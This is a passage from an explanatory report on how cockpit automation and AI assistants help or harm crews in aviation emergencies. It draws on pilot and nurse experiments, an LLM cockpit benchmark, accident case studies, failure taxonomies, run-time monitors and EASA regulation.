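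The highlights influenced pilots too. Some airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runways briefly, if at all, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many of those who saw the red markings found them hard to ignore, although they knew the runways were safe. A designer who leaves out the recommendation can still influence pilots through the choice of colours.

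With eight pilots in each group, the study gives reasonable evidence that recommendations misled pilots, but little evidence that highlights were safer. If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least as large as six against one in that direction would arise by chance about one time in 50, or about one in 16 after allowing for the three such comparisons the researchers made. The gap between recommendations and highlights, six against four, could easily be chance.

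Two features of the test may have exaggerated the harm. The pilots flew alone, whereas a colleague in a normal crew might have mentioned the traffic. The researchers also named Hanover as one of three acceptable airports if a pilot asked for the airline's preference. But it was realistic for the aid to be right in the first two emergencies and have a gap in the third, because pilots would mostly see such a system give good advice. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Smith and others, which compared three increasingly automated versions of a flight-planning tool, as further evidence that recommendations lead people to rely on a system too much.

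The group with both kinds of help did no worse than the group with highlights alone, which the lumberjack effect would not predict. These pilots had used the table during normal flight and often had a plan before anything went wrong. In the medical emergency, many had already picked Casablanca, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. The group decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with only recommendations, though the evidence for this difference is weaker than researchers usually require. Preparation helped less in the other two emergencies. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on. Most had not prepared for the airport closure, which left them plenty of time to respond.

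Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the aid was most useful for putting so much information in one place. They disagreed about recommendations, which 17 welcomed and 11 rejected or found unhelpful. Several suggested that the aid should not give a recommendation until the pilot had made a decision. One compared this to a captain who keeps his preference to himself until the first officer has spoken, so that the first officer does not simply agree. Other experiments have found that withholding advice until people decide reduces overreliance, but people dislike it, and it leaves them without help while they are deciding.

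### What changes when a system learns from data

Zhang's aid had a gap that anyone could have found by reading its list of criteria. Seventeen of the pilots asked questions about that list, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and the researchers could have answered each one exactly. A system that learns its behaviour from examples has no such list. Its designers can say what data they trained it on and how often it was right in tests, but they cannot easily say which combinations of circumstances will make it fail.

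A learned system can also be wrong without any sign of trouble. When the speed readings went wrong on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, but a language model asked about an unfamiliar fault will usually produce an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one. Designers can add an estimate of the system's confidence, like the one that helped instructor pilots judge an icing aid. But Zhang and colleagues point out that models can be wrong with high confidence, and a false estimate could make bad advice more persuasive.

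*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 large language models carried out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit for two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, while someone else was assumed to be flying. The model could read instruments and set controls such as the fuel selector, and the simulation worked out the effects. For example, an engine would restart only if the model had done the necessary steps in a workable order.

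The researchers used the aircraft's handbooks to write 73 tasks with 259 safety rules, such as a ban on a certain setting while a certain fault persists. Each model tried each task three times. A run failed if the model missed any goal or broke any safety rule, even if it later corrected the violation. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs with no safety violation | Tasks completed in all three runs |
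|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

The best models rarely took dangerous actions but often left work incomplete. Two-thirds of all failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as a running engine, but left something else undone. A pilot might easily miss such an omission, because the most visible part of the emergency would be over. Only 20 of the 1,604 failures came from a model that finished the task but broke a safety rule.

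The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6-sol, the best of them, succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs and completed 39 tasks all three times. Its other 42 successes came from at least 21 tasks that it completed only once or twice. Yuan and colleagues found that models omitted steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. A pilot who has seen a written checklist work once has good reason to expect it to work again, because its steps are the same every time, but one successful demonstration of a language model is much weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

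In failed runs, several models justified actions with reasoning that sounded sensible for aircraft in general but contradicted the handbook for the aircraft they were operating. An experienced pilot new to that type could make the same mistake, and would have trouble catching it in a model's advice.

These scores probably understate what a cockpit assistant could do, because the models had no handbook text and no way to look up a checklist. The test therefore measured what they remembered as well as how carefully they worked. Newer models may also do better. But the tasks came from existing procedures, and the benchmark does not measure how the models would handle an emergency like flight 32's, for which no handbook gives the complete answer. It also had no human pilots to compare with the models or to catch their errors.

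### What wrong predictions did to nurses

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to AI that is sometimes wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods (who, with Sarter, described automation surprise) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely. In each of ten cases, participants used vital signs, laboratory results and other data to rate their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant more concern about patients heading for an emergency and less about the others.

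The participants worked under four conditions. In the first, they had no AI help. In the second, they saw the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon. In the third, the AI marked the data relevant to the patient's condition. In the fourth, they saw both the estimate and the marked data.

Accurate predictions improved nurses' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but when the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. If performance is the difference between nurses' concern for patients in danger and their concern for other patients, a fall of that size means they worried more about the patients who were safe. In an invented example, if nurses without AI gave an average concern rating of 7 to patients in danger and 4 to the others, a loss of 110 per cent would turn the gap of 3 points into one of −0.3.

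The marked data did little to prevent this, even when they did not support the prediction. Participants could also see the vital signs, but the estimate appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect overwhelmed everything else. Zhang's pilots reacted similarly to red highlights on runways they knew were safe. Explanations therefore may not protect people from a wrong answer that is more prominent and quicker to read.

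The nursing figures give a rough idea of how often such an aid could be badly wrong before it did more harm than good. If a right prediction gains 55 points and a badly wrong one loses 100, the aid helps on average as long as it is badly wrong less than about 35 per cent of the time (55/155). Many systems would stay well below that rate across all their uses, but the rate that matters to a crew is the one for the emergency they are in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant is badly wrong on 1 per cent of all questions but in 40 per cent of emergencies unlike anything in its training data. It would make those emergencies worse on average, despite its excellent overall record.

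The percentages and the threshold do not carry over directly to pilots. Nearly all the participants were students, and most were undergraduates. Each judged only ten cases, whereas pilots train repeatedly on the systems they use, work in pairs and can sometimes test advice by watching how the aircraft responds. An error in the experiment was a misplaced rating, but a pilot's error can be fatal. Professionals may do better, as the air traffic controllers in an earlier experiment apparently did.

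The general pattern is more likely to carry over to the cockpit, because pilots have shown it on aviation tasks. Commercial pilots with a wrong icing aid did worse than pilots with no aid, and airline pilots overlooked the traffic at Hanover. In both experiments the evidence against the advice was available or easy to think of. The nursing study adds a much larger sample and a direct test of explanations, but it is weaker evidence of how often trained crews would make such errors or how quickly they would recover.

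### AI assistants in simulators and aircraft

Some developers try to reduce errors by making the AI consult documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. Cassidy Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes one such assistant, which runs on a tablet. When a pilot asks about a warning light, the assistant searches the manuals and checklists for relevant passages and uses them to write its answer. Its developers say this takes seconds, while a pilot would have to leaf through the documents. They worked extensively to stop it from inventing information.

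An assistant that uses the manual addresses the biggest limitation of Yuan and colleagues' test, but it can still find the wrong passage or misread the right one. It also cannot find a procedure that the manual doesn't contain. For flight 32 it might have brought up the fuel checklist faster, but the crew already had the checklist and needed to judge whether it was safe to transfer fuel in a damaged wing.

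The Stanford team first staged rare and cascading failures in a full-motion simulator. Then 24 pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The researchers measured workload, decisions and how well the pilots diagnosed hard-to-interpret system failures. They were still analysing the results when Stanford described the project, so the test does not yet show whether the assistant helped.

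DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, ran a comparable trial in a simulator. From 29 September to 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots used AIR-DA, an AI assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing. Each pilot flew three situations with it and three without. On the ground, it followed the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In cruise, it supported decisions and later helped the pilot prepare for arrival. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust. DLR had not yet evaluated the data when it described the trial.

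Eye tracking could help explain any errors. If a pilot accepts bad advice without looking at the instrument that contradicts it, the problem is a failure to check, and better training or a different layout might help. If the pilot looks and still accepts the advice, as many nurses may have done, more information on the screen is unlikely to prevent the error.

DLR also wants to know whether such an assistant could support flying with only one pilot in the cockpit for part or all of a flight. That would remove the colleague who is now the main check on bad advice. The crew of flight 32 settled their doubts about ECAM by talking them through, and one of them went to look at the wing. A lone pilot would have to question the assistant while flying the aircraft, with no other person to notice what the pilot and the assistant had both missed.

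A separate DLR project developed an assistant for time-critical diversions. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that pilots and controllers need more than good performance to trust a system. They also need training, a gradual introduction, and clear information about what the system can and cannot do. These measures are sensible, but trust is useful only if it rises and falls with the system's accuracy. Most of Zhang's pilots who had only recommendations followed the aid to Hanover, even though they knew it considered nothing outside its table.

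In the same project's simulations of air traffic control, human controllers working with an AI controller handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for their airspace. The reported results do not cover how the humans coped if the AI failed while traffic was above that maximum.

Trials that compare pilots with and without an assistant can measure its benefit but may miss its errors. Suppose it gives seriously wrong advice once in 50 uses, an invented rate. A trial the size of the Learjet test, with 24 flights and one use in each, would have a 62 per cent chance of producing no such error. With 21 pilots flying three situations each, or 63 uses, the chance would still be 28 per cent. The researchers at Ohio State therefore want developers to test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Zhang and colleagues could measure overreliance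 because they had put a known gap in the aid. Neither the Stanford nor the AIR-DA announcement mentions a deliberate error of that kind.

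## How to judge when a system will hurt

Before an airline buys a system or a regulator approves it, someone has to judge how it will behave in emergencies it has not yet encountered. Researchers have sorted past failures into types, which helps with this judgment if the type predicts how well a crew will cope.

### Types of failure

Skraaning and Jamieson, who reported the Halden nuclear experiments, proposed one way to classify automation failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), because they thought experimenters staged too narrow a range of them. In an elementary failure, the automation loses a function because its own hardware or programming breaks down. In a systemic failure, it keeps working but interacts badly with other parts of the aircraft, for example by acting on data from a faulty sensor. In an interaction breakdown, it works but the crew cannot follow what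 it is doing, often because of a hidden change of mode. Slips and misunderstandings by people and organisations form a separate group.

As a rough prediction, the crew must do the work themselves after an elementary failure, while in a systemic failure they must first notice that the automation is wrong. But real accidents can be hard to classify. Skraaning and Jamieson, replying to 15 commentaries on their article, classed the Asiana crash as both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown. They called the loss of airspeed readings from icing on Midwest Express flight 490 an elementary failure, although their original list of systemic failures included faulty or unavailable sensors. Air France flight 447 could therefore be classed as elementary or systemic.

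In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) asks who gets to decide that automation is "overly complex". A pilot's unfamiliarity with a system may look like a training problem when the trouble is an interface that makes the system hard to learn on the job. Chiou would apply several labels to one failure, so that the people responsible for design, training and testing have to deal with it together. Skraaning and Jamieson also concede to Endsley, another critic, that they have no evidence yet that people respond differently to the types of failure they classify. They are now testing systemic failures in simulators. For now, their classification is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting harm.

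*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) starts from Jens Rasmussen's theory of how people work. At the skill level, people make continuous, practised movements, such as steering. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a known response. At the knowledge level, they reason from an understanding of how things work, which is necessary when no rule fits. An autopilot holding a heading resembles a skill. MCAS followed a rule, trimming the nose down whenever a few set conditions were true.

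On the two MAX flights that crashed, the faulty sensor indicated a stall from the start while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that anyone who saw that reading and knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was broken. The pilots' instruments did not show that reading. Automation that follows rules goes wrong when a rule's condition is true but the reason for the rule is absent. Engineers can look for such cases before an accident by asking what else could make each rule's condition true.

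Van Paassen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automation had reached the knowledge level, so people had to do the reasoning at that level. That is less certain now that large language models can reason in words about an unfamiliar fault, although the best model in AeroCopilotBench still failed more than a quarter of its runs on known procedures.

One taxonomy divides failures into four classes. Basic failures are broken parts. In design-induced failures, the equipment works as designed, but its designers misjudged the circumstances. When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX, for instance, a device opened the cockpit door because cabin pressure had dropped, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. In coordination failures, the crew cannot see or predict what the automation will do. In systemic failures, several functions interfere with each other. On a Turkish Airlines 737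 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments of a landing and cut the power, while the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled. Skraaning and Jamieson object that only the basic and design-induced classes correspond clearly to Rasmussen's levels.

Van Paassen and colleagues also distinguish closed tasks from open ones, and this distinction is more useful for judging a system in advance. Running an elevator is a nearly closed task, because the elevator moves in an empty shaft and stops at a fixed set of floors. Driving in street traffic is an open task, because the surroundings keep changing and are hard to measure. The computer that controls a jet engine has a fairly closed task, and it is so reliable that direct control by the pilots could not make the engine safer. Most cockpit tasks lie in between, and nobody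 has a scale for measuring how open a task is.

Mumaw argues that the failure that matters is in the interface. It should show the crew the automation's targets and limits, whether the data are valid, and whether the result is reasonable for the flight. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, had already blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. If they are right, the same automation should do less harm with a better display. That prediction is testable but limited, since no display would have given the Nord 262's crew more time after they lost thrust just after takeoff.

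Endsley classified another researcher's list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents by what went wrong between crew and automation. Crews were out of the loop or had poor awareness in 58 per cent of cases, had trouble directing the automation in 36 per cent, and were confused about it in 27 per cent. Some cases had more than one of these problems. In 61 per cent, complicated logic made the automation do something that crews did not expect or that did not suit the situation. Only 8 per cent involved false input, which makes the MAX crashes unusual among automation accidents. These shares cannot show which systems are dangerous, because the list leaves out flights on which a confused crew recovered.

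### Brittleness and foresight

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. A system with the opposite quality can extend its capacity, as a hospital emergency room does when it reorganises after a disaster. The landing calculator that gave the crew of Qantas flight 32 no answer was brittle in this sense. A less brittle program would have shown the calculated distance with a warning that it was longer than the runway.

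Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to collapse by how much of its capacity it has used. On the China Airlines 747, the autopilot had used 87 per cent of its capacity about 100 seconds before the captain switched it off, although the aircraft was hardly banked. Where a limit is a known number, a display could show the crew the margin shrinking. MCAS had no such margin to display, because it was responding to a false reading and could have kept doing so.

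In *Solving the brittleness problem* (2026), Mohrmann, who was also first author on the fuel-leak study, applies the idea to the crew and aircraft together. Mohrmann argues that predictable automation and crews who have learned to follow procedures do very well in known conditions and badly when no procedure applies. Designers' assumptions may fail in two ways. Crews may have lost more knowledge and flexibility than designers think, so that even known but rare failures baffle them. Or aircraft may become so complicated that crews with all the skills designers expect still cannot work out what is happening.

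Airlines can test for lost knowledge now by giving crews known failures in unfamiliar forms. Casner's earlier study did this, and pilots who had passed the standard drills struggled. The prediction about future aircraft is harder to test. Mohrmann supports the argument with accidents from the past two decades, but accidents chosen because crews failed to adapt cannot show how often crews do adapt.

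The brittleness explanation can also be circular. After any crash, investigators can find something that the designers did not foresee. If they call a failure unanticipated because the system handled it badly, the claim that automation hurts in unanticipated failures is true by definition and useless for judging a new system.

The rarity of a failure is not enough to judge whether a system will hurt. Woods describes surprise as a mismatch between events and people's model of the system, not simply a matter of low probability, and adds that people easily become overconfident about where a system's limits lie. The engineers of the DC-10 had considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems and dismissed it as too unlikely. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In each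 case somebody had anticipated the failure, but the crew had no practised response that fitted it.

It is better to judge from records whether a failure was foreseen. Before an accident, a regulator can check whether the safety analysis lists the failure, whether a test reproduced it with all the alerts that would accompany it, and whether crews have practised it in conditions like those they would face. The A330's safety analysis listed blocked speed probes, but pilots had practised the failure only at low altitude. Unwanted activation of MCAS was also listed in its safety analysis, but no test had reproduced it with all the accompanying alerts.

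Engineers can also assume that a sensor's reading is wrong, for whatever reason, and work out what the system would do. This helps because they cannot list every way a sensor might go wrong. It would have exposed the danger of MCAS without anybody having to imagine a repair company's calibration mistake.

Manufacturers cannot test every combination of failures. If 20 systems on an aircraft can fail, there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 167,960 groups of nine. The pilots of Qantas flight 32 entered nine failed systems in their landing-distance calculator. Some emergencies will therefore remain unforeseen, however careful the designers are.

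Because pilots often compensate for a system's weaknesses, its good record may owe a lot to them and be weak evidence of how it would perform with fewer pilots. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, argues that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because other people adapt to make up for their weaknesses. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, found in data from normal flights that pilots regularly deal with malfunctions and with systems that do not work as expected.

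### Questions to ask in advance

The same system can help in one emergency and hurt in another, so it makes sense to assess one system in one kind of emergency at a time. Seven questions cover most of the lessons from the accidents and experiments.

Automation usually helps in an emergency that its designers planned for, such as high ground ahead. The record of analysis, testing and practice shows whether they planned for it.

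Does the system depend on the part that failed? If it does not, it usually frees the crew to deal with the fault, as the autopilot did on flight 32. If it does, it may stop or act on false data. Engineers can trace these links from drawings and software, so this is the easiest question to answer objectively. They should trace every system that uses the part. On the MAX, the bad sensor also lowered the captain's displayed altitude by more than 200 feet and the displayed speed by 13 knots, according to van Paassen and colleagues, so a single fault set off several warnings at once.

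The risk depends partly on whether the system informs the crew, recommends an action, or acts by itself. A crew may notice that information is wrong before using it, but a wrong action changes the aircraft's path at once. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue that designers should use technology only to inform people until it can take over a whole task with perfect reliability, because partial automation leaves people to handle the moments they are least ready for.

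That rule is too strict for airliners. Autopilots are partial automation, and accidents have become much rarer in aircraft that rely on them. Young and Stanton draw mainly on cars, whose drivers have far less training than pilots, and they accept that automating a small, separate part of a task can be harmless. They also acknowledge that waiting could lead to more deaths. In some models, automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

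One test is whether the crew can see what the system is doing and how close it is to its limits. The China Airlines autopilot caused harm because it hid the growing problem. It did not depend on the failed engine, so it would have looked safe to someone who asked only whether the system relied on the part that failed.

The crew needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the aircraft can no longer recover. Designers may underestimate how long it takes to understand the problem, as Boeing did with MCAS.

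One test is whether the crew can switch the system off and fly safely without it. A button within reach is not enough if they do not know which button to press, or if the aircraft is hard to control afterwards. *The Gold and the Failed Results of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Holley, Miller and Halawi, 2026) cites a count of 61 airline accidents between 2000 and 2020 in which crews failed to override an automated function that had given an inappropriate command. The count excludes flights on which crews did override the function, so it cannot give a failure rate, but it shows that having the means to intervene often does not help.

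A system is more likely to hurt in an emergency if the pilots have not practised without it recently and in similar conditions. Practice at low altitude did not prepare the crew of flight 447 for an emergency at high altitude.

Counting good and bad answers would be misleading. A system that depends on the failed part, acts by itself and leaves the crew only seconds to respond is dangerous even if the other answers are good. A system that only informs a crew with an hour to spare can be wrong without doing much damage. A system with bad answers may still be worth having if it makes ordinary flights safer and the emergency is rare enough, as the break-even formula shows.

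### Five cases

| Question | Autoland, pilot incapacitated | Air France 447, blocked probes | 737 MAX, false sensor reading | Alerts on Qantas 32, engine burst | AI diversion adviser, airport closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did designers plan for it? | Yes | Partly | Not with every alert at once | For each fault, not for the combination | Only for the factors in its data |
| Does it depend on what failed? | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, but it may lack a vital fact |
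| Does it inform or act? | Acts | Acted, then disconnected | Acts repeatedly | Informs | Recommends |
| Can the crew see its state and limits? | Mostly | Poorly | No | Yes, but it takes long to read | Partly |
| How much time is there? | No takeover needed | Seconds | Seconds between activations | Most of an hour | Up to an hour |
| Can the crew do without it? | No | It had already stopped | Yes, if they find the switches in time | Yes, with more work | Yes |
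| Have they practised without it? | Does not apply | Not at high altitude | Not with this fault | Partly | Yes, for now |
| Likely effect | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Unclear | Unclear |

Autoland is one of the easiest systems to judge, even though it acts by itself and nobody on board may be able to take over. If the only pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft will almost certainly crash without Autoland, so even an unreliable version would be an improvement. The judgement is less clear for an event like the one near Aspen, where two conscious pilots could have landed the aircraft, because Autoland then has to perform better than they would.

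For flight 447, the answers suggest that the automation did harm through how it stopped and what it had left the crew unprepared to handle. They do not imply that a crash was likely, since other crews survived the same kind of handover.

Automation on Flight 32 seems helpful or harmful depending on whether one considers a single fault or the whole emergency. SKYbrary warns that diagnostic systems are limited in handling multiple failures, and the crew did lose time to repeated checklists, but every message was accurate. Judging the aircraft's systems separately helps. The autopilot clearly helped, the landing calculator clearly did not, and the value of the alerts depends on how a crew would have managed without them.

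These questions can miss a problem, as the AI adviser shows. It can recommend an airport with no room for more aircraft even when it is working as designed, because nobody thought to include airport capacity. A reviewer who also overlooks capacity will answer every question favourably. Only a test with real pilots and realistic emergencies is likely to reveal the omission.

The questions came partly from these same cases, so the good fit in the table doesn't prove that the questions work. In a fair test, reviewers would answer them for several systems without knowing those systems' records, and researchers would then compare the answers with how crews perform in a simulator when each system fails.

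### What changes the answers

A display that lets people check the automation can reduce the harm. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and after a long run of perfect advice it recommended a manoeuvre that would have taken one aircraft too close to another. A controller's normal radar screen shows traffic from above, but half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights and paths.

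The first wrong recommendation made results much worse for people without the side view and only somewhat worse for those with it. The side view also improved situation awareness and slightly improved results when the advice was right, so in this experiment the added safety did not reduce routine performance, at least in the measures that Wickens reports. But the experiment did not include a comparable failure of an aid that only detects conflicts, so it is unclear whether the side view would have made the more automated aid as safe as the less automated one.

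Marking the relevant data helped the nursing students in the Ohio State experiment much less than the side view helped the controllers. The students could already see the vital signs, whereas the side view showed the controllers something they had not seen before. A display may therefore help most when it supplies evidence that people need for a check and don't already have, and least when it adds an explanation to a prominent answer. Two experiments in different professions are not enough to establish this, but a designer could easily test it.

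Involving people in choosing actions also helps, though it has some drawbacks. Wickens and colleagues had people at the University of Michigan move a simulated robotic arm of the kind NASA uses in space. Participants controlled the arm by hand, followed a line on the screen that showed the best path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After the participants had practiced for several hours and completed six trials with correct guidance, the researchers supplied wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. They also disabled the warning about nearby hazards.

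When the guidance was right, the autopilot gave the best results. When it was wrong, people using the autopilot did worst, while those who steered along the line themselves did only slightly worse than people without guidance. Steering forced them to keep watching where the arm was going. The participants were not professional operators, and the evidence that trained crews show the same pattern is much weaker.

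Leaving the decision to the crew usually slows it down. In the diversion experiment, pilots without recommendations took more than a minute longer to decide after an engine failure. Crews have that extra minute when choosing an airport, but not when another aircraft is 25 seconds away. A fighter pilot who has passed out cannot act on information at all. Designers have the strongest reason to leave the choice to the crew when the decision can wait a minute and the system might lack an important fact.

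Training can reduce the risks that come from too little practice and too little time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Woods said that he and his colleagues recommended in the mid-1990s that pilots practise more non-routine situations, including cascades of events. He said the industry still had not taken this seriously. Landman's small experiment on varied training supports the recommendation.

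Mohrmann wants pilots to be good at following procedures and staying within limits in familiar situations, and at questioning assumptions and testing several explanations in unfamiliar ones. Mohrmann credits compliance for much of the industry's safety record, so encouraging pilots to improvise is risky. A crew that wrongly decides its emergency is unfamiliar may abandon a checklist that would have worked. Stress also quickly weakens the reasoning needed in an unfamiliar emergency, so pilots would need to practise recovering from surprise as well as solving unfamiliar problems.

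Changing pilots' training costs less than redesigning an aircraft, but training cannot compensate for every design. Pilots who had practised with MCAS would have known which switches to use, but they would still have had to use them before the trim wheel became too hard to turn.

Finally, manufacturers can test people and systems together on cases where the system is wrong, as the Ohio State researchers recommend. AI systems need their own tests, because people may treat failures differently if they think a machine is intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. One member was a researcher who pretended to be an artificial pilot and made mistakes on purpose, such as misunderstanding requests. When part of the display failed, the other two members worked around it by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed artificial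 pilot failed, they repeated their requests and often gave up on the photograph. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did. An airline pilot would be more confident than these novices, but a new first officer with a highly regarded AI assistant might react similarly.

Existing experiments cover only part of the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of automated-driving studies in which 93 failures fit the Halden researchers' classification. Eighty-two involved unexpected or hidden changes of mode and 22 involved sudden takeovers, with some counted under both, but only two involved systemic failures such as bad data. The MAX crashes were systemic failures, which these experiments rarely stage.

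### Limits and monitors for learned systems

The usual standard for aviation software, DO-178C, was written for programs whose behaviour engineers can trace to written requirements. It sets up to 71 objectives, depending on which of five levels of failure severity applies. Machine learning fits this standard poorly, mainly because engineers cannot trace each output to a requirement or be sure how the system will respond to an input unlike its training data. Holley and colleagues give a different reason, that machine learning constantly evolves, but this applies only to systems that keep learning in service. A developer can freeze a trained system so that the same input always gives the same output.

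Developers can state a system's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a system that advises pilots on where to divert, the limits might include the aircraft types, regions, weather and kinds of failure on which the developer has tested it. A pilot can then check a document to see whether the designers planned for a particular emergency. However, the document will leave out any condition the developer did not think of, such as a crowded airport.

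Pilots cannot check a list of limits during an emergency, but a separate program can do it for them through run-time monitoring. The monitor compares the system's inputs with the stated limits and its outputs with simple safety rules. If something is out of bounds, it warns the crew, blocks the output or switches to a simpler backup. The monitor can be conventional software, so engineers can examine it thoroughly even if they cannot fully explain the system being monitored. According to Holley and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has suggested similar safeguards: a human in the loop, an independent monitor and a backup system that checks the AI's output.

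A monitor could reject any airport whose runway was too short for the damaged aircraft, but it could not detect that Hanover was about to run out of space unless somebody had given it a rule for that. A monitor that checks each input separately can also miss a dangerous combination. The weight, the altitude and each failure might be within the tested range even though the developer never tested them together.

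False alarms are another problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in 10,000 takes a system outside its limits, and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of these flights but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million flights it would give 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so crews would learn to ignore it.

A monitor that switches a system off also hands its task to the pilots, possibly at the worst moment. This hardly matters if the system only gives advice, such as which airport to use, because the pilots can decide for themselves. But if a learned system is flying the aircraft, the designer needs a backup that can hold the aircraft steady while the crew works out what has happened.

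### What regulators require

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was still working on its AI rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA finishes both, manufacturers have a good idea of what EASA will want but no final AI requirements to meet.

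In June EASA also extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking before rules exist, to systems that learn by trial and reward and to what it calls advanced automation. EASA expects some of these systems to operate with their human user remote or absent. A regulator could not count on anyone aboard such flights to notice a fault or switch the system off.

Cockpit advisers are closer to use. FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the system's reasoning. That makes it safer than a system that acts on its own. But the way it presents options can still steer a pilot, as the red runway markings did in the diversion experiment, so EASA would need to see how pilots behave when the comparison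 leaves something out.

The US FAA published an AI roadmap in 2024, which Mohrmann cites along with EASA's. A roadmap is a plan for developing methods and policy, not a standard for manufacturers to meet.

Holley and colleagues report that EASA has pulled back from single-pilot and reduced-crew operations and suspended further work on them, though they rely on another publication for this and give few details. EASA's caution fits the experience of flight 32 and the Lion Air flight that landed, where the pilots relied on each other to make sense of the warnings.
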